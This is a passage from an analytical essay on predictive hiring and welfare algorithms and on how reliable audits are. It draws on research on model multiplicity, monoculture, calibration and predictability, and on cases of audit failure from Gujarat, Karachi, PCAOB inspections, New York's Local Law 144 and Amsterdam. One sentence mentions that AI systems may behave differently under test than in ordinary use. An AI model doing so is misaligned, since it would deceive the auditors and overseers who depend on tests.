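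Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that disagreement is greatest near the pass mark and disproportionately affects minorities. It also cites the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the problem a lender faces when it refuses someone whom an equally accurate model would have approved. The lender can defend using a model, but it can't cite accuracy as a reason for choosing the one that led to the refusal.

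Singh and Castillo's findings on how often this happens are fairly reassuring. They used data on about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build a set of similarly accurate models that weighed the inmates' characteristics differently. The models' predictions for individuals matched substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. But the models all used the same kind of record. Two hiring vendors, one using games and the other using video interviews, would presumably disagree more.

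Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. An employer could do something similar by passing everyone who passes either tool. If the tools' errors are unrelated, the number of able applicants who pass would rise from 1,600 to 1,920, and the number of unsuitable ones from 1,600 to 2,880. The employer would then have 1,600 more people to interview. It might reasonably refuse to do that for a junior post, but a parole board has less excuse for rejecting this approach.

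Another option is to let software decide only where several models agree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this reduces conflicting predictions in medicine and improves accuracy. In the hiring example, the two tools would agree on 6,800 applicants and be correct on 94% of them. A recruiter would read the other 3,200 files, which would cost $64,000 at half an hour per file and $40 an hour.

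Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that it may also create two classes of applicant. Models tend to be least certain about groups with little data, so members of those groups would more often face a longer wait and depend on the judgement of whichever official picked up the file. Sargeant and colleagues think showing the official the prediction with a warning is legally safer in Britain, but they aren't sure it leads to better decisions.

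### When many employers buy the same tool

Someone who fails one employer's tool can apply elsewhere, but this helps only if the next employer's tool makes different mistakes. If ten employers used tools with unrelated errors, an able applicant would have about a one in ten million chance of failing all of them. If they all used the same tool on the same data, the same 400 able people would fail every time.

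Bommasani and colleagues examined how close the real market comes to this, using pymetrics data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, but different positions usually had different models.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned down the average share of applicants, 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get, but the actual rate was also significantly higher than a baseline that allowed for this. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. By contrast, when researchers in an earlier study sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the pattern of rejections looked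 as if each company had decided independently.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But if people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they would need 25 applications to get their risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were unrelated.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think this kind of exclusion is less worrying than it looks. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the employers share a tool. The employers also can't all hire the same favourite, so someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next. Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several different tools together can outperform any one of them, and a single shared tool tends to favour familiar kinds of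 candidate over unfamiliar ones who might do well.

They are right about the total in a single round of hiring. Over several years, however, a shared tool may keep failing the same people, and long unemployment damages health and savings. These repeated failures also weaken the argument that applicants don't need an opt-out because they can always apply elsewhere.

### Forty people and no errors

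The testers may also have tried the tool on too few people like the applicant. Say they test it on 40 able applicants who stammer, and it passes all of them. A tool that wrongly rejected 7% of such people would still pass 40 in a row about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers have therefore ruled out only error rates above roughly 7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need to test about 300 such applicants without an error.

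Few employers could find that many. If 1% of the 10,000 applicants stammer and a fifth of those are able, there are 20 people to test. A tool that treats them like everyone else will reject four of them on average, but it could easily reject anywhere from one to seven by chance. Seven rejections is a rate of 35%, which would look like serious discrimination. And a tool that really did reject 35% of able people who stammer would still reject four or fewer of the 20 about 12% of the time, and would look normal.

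*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard audits raise false alarms about small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, and miss real disparities in larger ones. Ferrara's alternative adjusts the test to the size of the group and marks a "no-power zone" for groups with too few people to tell whether a disparity exists. An honest audit would leave many groups in that zone, and it would be wrong to treat them as having passed.

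Pooling data from many employers gives a larger sample but can hide low ratios in individual positions. Across all pymetrics positions, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants got a recommendation. That is a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. They had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race.

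### Calibration and equal error rates

Huq partly models his proposed right on calibration, but software can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If an employer's software gave each of the 10,000 applicants a 20% chance of being able, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 20% of them are, but it wouldn't help the employer choose among them. Software can also be calibrated for the whole population but wrong about particular groups, and Sargeant and colleagues note that developers rarely check for this.

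Even good calibration within every group conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that errors should fall equally on each group. In the following example, a high score in either group means an 80% chance of being able, and a low score means a 10% chance. The employer passes everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Able applicants | 450 | 310 |
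| Applicants with high scores | 500 | 300 |
| Able applicants with low scores | 50 | 70 |
| Share of able applicants rejected | 11% | 23% |
| Share of other applicants passed | 18% | 9% |

An able person in group B is twice as likely to miss out as an able person in the other group, even though people with the same score are equally likely to be able in both groups. This happens because a larger share of group B has low scores, and a tenth of the people with low scores are able.

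The employer could equalise the rejection rates by also passing half of group B's low scorers. But then only 42% of the people it passed from group B would be able, compared with 80% from group A, so a pass would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Mathematicians have proved that no calibrated tool can have equal error rates across groups with different base rates (here, different shares of able people), except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

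An auditor can report both figures but can't resolve the conflict. The base rates may also be suspect. If "able" means "well rated by past managers", group B's lower base rate could partly result from how those managers rated people.

### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that an organisation shouldn't assume a rule suits someone just because it is accurate on average. Before applying the rule, the organisation must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and it must take more care when the decision could do more harm. They compare this to a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender individually.

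Whether a rule is good enough for the harm at stake depends on how much relevant information about the person it uses and how much uncertainty remains. More information isn't always better, because a program that compares a patient with similar past patients will find fewer matches as the description gets more detailed. And no amount of data removes all uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of predicting at birth whether a baby will one day commit murder. So much depends on things that haven't happened yet that no prediction could justify locking the child up for life.

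The right doesn't depend on whether the decision was correct. A judge who sentences people by flipping a coin wrongs a defendant even if the sentence happens to be right, and an organisation that took proper care can make a mistake without violating anyone's right. The right also doesn't let people cancel decisions they dislike. Someone who contests a decision would first have to show that the organisation had neglected the harm, the information or the uncertainty. The organisation could reply that doing better would have cost too much or harmed others, but the person could still win by proposing a workable alternative.

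This would change what an audit has to prove. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of a secret risk assessment in his sentencing, partly because including gender made the tool more accurate. Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy is an average and that relying on it kept the court from seriously considering whether the tool suited Loomis's case.

The proposal fits criminal courts better than hiring. A court that isn't sure can choose the less harmful option. An employer with 200 vacancies and 2,000 able applicants must reject most of them, and giving one person the benefit of the doubt takes a place from another. Cen and Raghavan also accept that nobody can identify the exceptions in advance, because if anyone could, the developer would correct the rule. So the right amounts to a required level of confidence. The imaginary hiring tool is right about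 94% of the people it rejects, which may be enough to turn down a job application but is far too low for a prison sentence.

### How predictable people are

Better data might reduce the uncertainty, and a 2017 competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, tested by how much. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The teams received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also saw six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

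The organisers scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right about someone.

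The lowest scores call for some caution. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no events that differ in how common they are, and only 6% of the families had been evicted.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended school online and had spent that term in the basement, often playing video games, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.

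Later studies have mostly found the same difficulty. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, with thousands of models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (about 0.6). They did not test the newest methods.

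A Dutch competition did include newer methods and far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams tried to predict who would have a child within three years, some of them using records for the entire population. The best model based on those records found 64% of the people who did, and the best model based on a much smaller survey found 66%. A fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than an older technique. The top five models using population records all missed the same 21% of new parents. Sivak and colleagues estimate that chance in conception and pregnancy is enough to prevent perfect prediction, but that it explains only part of the gap between the models' results and a perfect score.

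Some evidence points the other way. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, so the right kind of data can reveal a good deal about a person. Also, none of these studies predicted job performance, and a sample of someone's work from last week probably predicts their work next month better than data from childhood predicts adolescence. The studies are a reason to ask a vendor for evidence about the specific outcome it claims to predict, and to ask whether a much simpler model does as well.

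### Systems that fail on their own terms

Wang and colleagues go further and argue against a whole class of systems, which they call *predictive optimization*. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future, and the prediction is used to make a decision about her. They include risk scores in bail hearings and predictions of job performance, but not software that only applies a benefit's written rules.

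Their seven objections include poor targets, unrepresentative data, the limits of prediction and the difficulty of contesting a result. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out and offer her tutoring, but tutoring won't address the reason if she is leaving to move to another city.

Wang and colleagues checked the seven objections against eight widely used systems and found at least partial evidence that each objection applied to each system. They conclude that such systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. The public has gone along with these systems because of those promises, so an organisation that breaks those promises is exceeding the power people allowed it. Wang and colleagues would therefore presume any such system illegitimate until its developer shows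 how it avoids the flaws.

If they are right, the problem arises before anyone chooses between audits and consent. An audit against a bad target only certifies that the system predicts the wrong thing well. Consent doesn't help much either, because someone who agrees to a test its seller calls accurate hasn't agreed to an inaccurate one.

The evidence supports a demand for proof better than a general verdict. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because they have serious consequences and are widely used, and much of the evidence is partial, which they attribute to companies' secrecy. They accept that some uses are harmless, such as predicting who might want a holiday advertisement. They judge hiring less severely than bail because applicants can usually try another employer, but the pymetrics data make that less reassuring.

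One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, which gives everyone who meets a minimum standard an equal chance. An employer could draw its interviewees at random from the 3,200 people who passed its tool. The lottery would stop the employer from treating small differences in score as meaningful, but it would not help the 400 able people below the line unless the employer also lowered the standard.

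### Human judges generalise too

Defenders of testing can reply that all of this applies to human judges too. A recruiter who distrusts gaps in a CV also applies a general rule to an individual, and she may have based it on three bad hires. Cen and Raghavan concede that humans rely on averages, and Wang and colleagues that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. An applicant who opts out of the software is still judged by general rules, but the recruiter may not know she is using them, whereas an auditor could examine the software's.

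This is a good answer to anyone who objects to automated decisions only because they rest on data about other people. Whether the recruiter or the software makes fewer mistakes is a separate question. Even if they make equally many, two differences may matter to the applicant.

Recruiters' prejudices vary, so an applicant rejected by one for a two-year gap in her work history may find that the next doesn't mind it. She can also tell a recruiter something nobody thought to ask, for instance that she spent those two years caring for her dying father. Cen and Raghavan pointed out in 2022 that most models accept only a fixed set of inputs, so they couldn't take this into account. A language model that reads cover letters can, which makes the difference between a recruiter and a model smaller than it was. The difference is also small if the recruiter has hundreds of applications to read and little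 time for each.

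## How reliably audits find faulty systems

A test conducted honestly may still not settle whether the software judged a particular applicant correctly, and often nobody has checked whether the test was conducted honestly. If an employer may refuse an applicant's request to opt out because its software passed an audit, the applicant depends on the auditor as well as the software. Audits of hiring tools are only a few years old, so the best evidence about auditors comes from audits of factories and company accounts.

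### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest study is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The safeguards look strict on paper. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports.

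The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that owed this kind of audit. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly.
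- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without the auditors knowing in advance. For one air pollutant, suspended particulate matter, the old-system auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit. The colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with a fifth of the colleges' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors had written down a number under the limit without measuring anything.

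Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors'. If auditors rarely reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, roughly a third of their passes were false. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, which, on the same assumption, left about one pass in 12 false. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

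Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the trial.

The result supports the four parts as a package. Every plant in the new system got all four, so the trial doesn't show whether random assignment or higher pay would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor can still accept bribes if nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win business. They have some evidence, though not from the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. The setting also matters, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these plants in the year before the trial, which gave plants reason to fear a bad report.

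The auditors who passed so many polluting plants in Gujarat were third parties, but the plants chose and paid them. A law that requires an independent audit but lets the deployer choose and pay the auditor repeats the arrangement that failed there. California's hiring exception doesn't even require an independent audit.

### The Ali Enterprises certificate

The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi burned down on 11 September 2012, killing more than 250 people. RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the factory on 20 August under SA8000, a standard for decent and safe working conditions.

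Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* cites a federal report that found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor, and grids over the windows. According to the timeline, nobody from RINA had visited the factory. A local subcontractor had carried out the audits in June and July.

The campaign has spent years seeking compensation for the families, so it isn't a neutral source. RINA (2018) replies that the factory met the standard when the auditors visited but no longer did when it burned. The German discounter KiK, the factory's main customer, had also commissioned audits. In a statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, KiK said an independent firm carried out four rounds of audits, until no fire-safety problems remained.

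RINA's defence would clear its auditors, but it implies that conditions collapsed within two months of a satisfactory audit, which would make the certificate very weak evidence of the workers' safety in September. If the factory already had no alarms in July, the auditors missed something basic. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory had fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came.

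One fire can't show how many certified factories are dangerous. People know about this one because so many died, and nobody has a comparable list of certified factories where the exits were open. The fire is better evidence about certifiers' incentives. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which works with the survivors, reports in *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* that Italian prosecutors opened an investigation but RINA rejected compensation in talks with the families' lawyers. The center concludes that certificates "generate a high level of trust while incurring almost no legal risk".

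### Inspecting the people who audit accounts

American companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms. It re-examines a selection of their audits and must publish a report on each inspection. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm approved the accounts, or the controls behind them, without enough evidence.

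For the four largest firms, this share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025 it was 8%, or 20 of 256 audits. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report rates of about a third for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Faults were much more common in audits of brokerage firms, affecting 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

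Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these figures don't show that a third or two-thirds of all such audits are bad. The PCAOB (2026) also warns that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. For example, an auditor might skip half the checks on a company whose accounts are accurate. But someone who relies on an audit wants to know that the checks were done, and in the inspected audits they often weren't.

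The latest fall may partly reflect softer inspections. An essay in the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), notes that the Trump administration's securities regulator had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. If earlier trends had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so either the firms improved suddenly or the inspections became softer. One of the firms, EY, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The essay questions whether such improvements explain the whole drop but concedes that the alternative is speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

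An inspector for auditors therefore doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to watch the inspector too. But outsiders could at least see the 8% and ask about it.

### New York's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

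The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, which is the regulators' threshold for suspecting discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a lawsuit under older laws.

Impact ratios measure only whether groups pass at similar rates. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample. Even an excellent result in a New York audit is therefore no evidence that a tool can identify good workers, and California's exception applies only if the software both works and does not discriminate.

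For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the audits that employers are supposed to publish of their automated hiring tools. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

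This choice affects the published results too. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it, since the maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost far more. The published audits may therefore overrepresent tools with good results.

The city hasn't done much to find the rest. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller that called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depends heavily on complaints, but when the staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never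 reached the right department. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The city's oversight of its own AI use has a similar weakness, because it relies on agencies to report which tools they have (City & State, August 2026).

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reviews 116 New York audits by 11 auditors, which were all the researchers could find. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the more favorable result from Wright and colleagues, because each audit contains many ratios and most of them were high.

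A bigger problem is the data used to calculate the ratios. Most reports used records of real applicants, but the law allows invented "test data" when there are too few real records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit measured that function instead of the tool. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers often couldn't tell when this had happened.

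Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and the auditors leave them out. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.9, and rejects another 50 people whose race is unknown. If all 50 were Black, the tool passed 45 of 150 Black applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of worst case to the published figures and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing people resembled the others, the share was 28%. The audits therefore couldn't rule out discrimination, though neither figure shows that it occurred. Yet one vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One of the auditors gave out pass marks, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case in which it had failed anyone.

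An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios based on a few people, but it leaves those groups untested.

### Amsterdam tests its model and then drops it

Amsterdam put much more effort into Smart Check, a model it built to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city hoped to detect fraud without treating people unfairly. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and the city revised it after early tests found bias.

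The City of Amsterdam analysed the model for bias again before a live trial in 2023. The city wrote in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than a member of staff at judging which applications deserved a closer look.

The live trial was less encouraging. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women. According to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective. The city abandoned the project in autumn 2024 (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

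Defenders of testing can fairly claim Amsterdam's case as a success. The city tested its model, tried it on a limited scale, found the fault, stopped and let journalists study the case. Other organisations have done much less. In another article, Lighthouse Reports notes that Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and that France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

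Amsterdam's careful earlier analysis was reassuring, but the live trial showed that it was too optimistic. Tests on old records can mislead a city, as they can an employer, because the city knows the truth mainly about the applications that officials chose to investigate. If Amsterdam had offered applicants an opt-out and then withdrawn it because of the earlier analysis, it would have done so just before the trial. The American exemption for federal pilot programmes gets the order right, since people keep the choice to opt out, where possible, until there is evidence from real use.

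### What an auditor can see

How much an auditor can discover depends on what the deployer and the vendor hand over.

| The auditor has | The auditor can find out | The auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates for each group | Whether one group passes less often | The reason, and whether the right people passed |
| Permission to submit invented applications | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the score | Faults in combinations nobody tried |
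| Real applications and later results | How often the scores were right about people with known results | Errors about people the employer never hired |
| The model and its training data | What the software counts, and what it learned to predict | How recruiters use the score |

New York's law requires only the first row. Ferrara shows why that is a weak basis for concluding that software is unbiased. Software might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the effects cancel out on average. For instance, it might add five points for women with a degree and subtract five for women who took a career break, while giving men neither adjustment. If the two groups of women are the same size, the average score for women stays the same, but a woman with a career break and no degree still loses five points because she is a woman.

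An auditor who knows how much each fact contributed to each score can detect this. Ferrara's method trains a second program to guess an applicant's sex from those contributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, the software treats men and women differently, whatever their pass rates. An auditor who has only the applicants' details and their final ranking can run a simpler check of whether women rank below men with the same qualifications.

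Most New York employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues write that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system or training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore publish quite different reports on the same product.

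Privacy law can also restrict auditors' access. Amsterdam disclosed its models and extensive documentation, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing the scores of real welfare recipients. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports instead sent the city their own code, and officials ran it on the records and returned totals that identified nobody. This is a good compromise that employers could copy, though the auditor has to trust the deployer to run the code on complete records.

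More access doesn't remove every difficulty, because AI systems may also behave differently under test than they do in ordinary use.

### When a result goes out of date

New York's audits are valid for a year, but a report's date is a poor guide to whether it still applies. If a vendor updates its product every month, an audit in January covers one version, and employers may use 11 untested ones before the next audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 New York reports from 2023. The reports often lacked version numbers, so when a tool's pass rates changed between the two years, the researchers couldn't tell whether the tool, the applicants or the method had changed. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, which would give them a new date without any new testing.

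An audit can also become outdated when the people being assessed change, even if the software stays the same. A tool that gives credit for a well-written cover letter may have picked out careful applicants in 2022. Once most applicants have a language model write the letter, the tool gives credit for something almost everyone can produce with little effort. An audit in 2022 would have been correct about the applicants at the time, but its findings would not describe the later ones.

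*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a method for flagging individual decisions that look biased. Someone has to choose how strong the sign of bias must be before a human reviews the case, and a threshold that worked well on one dataset worked poorly on another. The paper recommends resetting the threshold for each deployment, using a sample of cases with known answers. One organization therefore can't safely reuse another's settings or audit results.

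An expiry date is still better than none, and California's exception doesn't have one. A better rule would also make the audit expire after a major update to the tool or a large change in who applies. An employer could easily detect some of these changes by tracking the share of applicants its tool passes. If the tool passed 40% during the audit and passes 25% six months later, something has changed and the old result deserves little weight.

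### Certifying a product and certifying a process

RINA describes SA8000 as a standard that encourages organisations to develop a management system. A certificate of this kind attests that an organisation has procedures for finding and fixing problems, while a product certificate means that a particular product passed a particular test. The difference is easy to miss, and it also mattered when a French company with a certified quality system filled breast implants with the wrong silicone.

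A hiring vendor could follow an exemplary procedure for testing how its software handles regional accents, record that the software did badly, and assign someone to look into it, while continuing to sell the software. Its process certificate would be accurate, but an applicant with the accent would still get a bad score. But a certified process may stay useful after an update has made a product certificate untrue. A deployer that wants to refuse opt-outs needs both certificates, because the applicant will face the current product and the next update will change it.

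The European Union's AI Act combines the two in a "conformity assessment". Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software for hiring, lending or public benefits, the developer must confirm that the system meets the law's requirements and that the developer has a proper quality management system. For those three uses, Article 43 lets the developer carry out the assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems if the developer hasn't fully applied recognised European standards. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that existing procedure.

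*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) therefore calls the act's duties on high-risk systems mostly self-regulatory. It contrasts them with the EU's rules for very large online platforms, which require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Software that rejects job applicants in Europe thus gets less outside checking than a very large social network does.

The act addresses expiry by requiring a developer to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The duties were originally due to apply to hiring, lending and benefits software in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, as part of the same Digital Omnibus that would loosen the rules on automated decisions.

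Self-assessment also lets the developer decide which problems to look for. The researcher Hilde Weerts advised a Dutch regulator that a test for bias may not be enough to evaluate the risk of discrimination, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Nearly 30 Dutch organisations have since written a joint guideline on applying fairness methods to profiling software, but it isn't binding.

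### Legal protection in return for a certificate

Some lawmakers would reward good assurance with a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some legal claims if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. As first drafted, the bill gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage.

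Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the legislature has since replaced, gave a company a defence if it found and fixed its own violation and also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the frameworks the act named, is a standard for management systems, so the defence depended partly on the company's procedures rather than on how its software performed.

A safe harbour can make audits more or less honest, depending on what it protects. New York's experience supports a limited one. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered protection to employers that publish audits under a local law. More companies might commission serious audits if they had, say, 90 days after publishing a bad result to fix the tool before anyone could use the audit against them.

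Legal protection for passing an audit does the opposite. An employer that escapes liability once its tool is certified will pay a good deal for an easy certificate, and auditors who want its business will have a reason to provide one. The Gujarat audit market had the same problem, with less at stake. If certification also removed the applicant's right to opt out, a wrong certificate would leave her unable to either opt out or sue.

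### The case for better audits

Defenders of assurance can reply that these were bad audits and that people know how to improve them. Their best evidence is Gujarat, where the reform removed most of the false passes within two years and the plants became cleaner. The regulator had worked with the researchers from the start, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* credits the trial with clear recommendations for better auditing. It would be unreasonable to give up on audits because the old auditors failed while ignoring how well the same audit firms did under better rules.

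Publishing audits is the easiest improvement to copy. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to a public archive, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data, and to keep old reports online. This would prevent an employer from quietly replacing last year's audit at the same web address, as some in New York did. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* adds that published audits help others learn to audit well.

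Liability would help with the remaining problem, that auditors lose little when they are wrong. If RINA had expected to compensate 250 families for a careless certificate, it might have sent its own staff to Karachi. Auditors who face that risk will charge more and refuse some clients, which is partly what liability is meant to achieve. But they may also qualify their reports so heavily that nobody can rely on them. Liability also works best when the harm is visible, and a wrongly rejected applicant rarely finds out that she was a good candidate.

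The Gujarat reform is harder to apply to hiring software for a similar reason. The colleges could repeat a pollution reading with the same kind of instrument a few days later. A second auditor can rerun a hiring tool's calculations and catch an invented ratio, but nobody can measure how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Random assignment, fixed fees and surprise checks would make auditors more honest about what they can measure, which is a large part of the problem in New York, but would help much less with unmeasured outcomes such as rejected applicants' job performance.

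Good audits also cost money, and they may cost more than the right they would replace. Suppose a thorough audit costs $50,000. The employer in the earlier example spends $6,000 when 300 applicants refuse its software, so honouring the refusals is much cheaper than the audit. If 100 employers share one audit, each pays only $500 and the audit becomes the cheaper option, but it then covers the product in general and provides little information about any one employer's applicants. Employers could share a central audit and then check the product on their own applicants, which would address that problem but reduce the saving.

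## Medical devices and what official approval has replaced

Medicine already has something like the shared central audit that hiring lacks. A government agency reviews a pacemaker or a program that reads scans, and thousands of hospitals then rely on that one review. In return, American law has taken away patients' right to sue over some devices, but not their right to refuse treatment.

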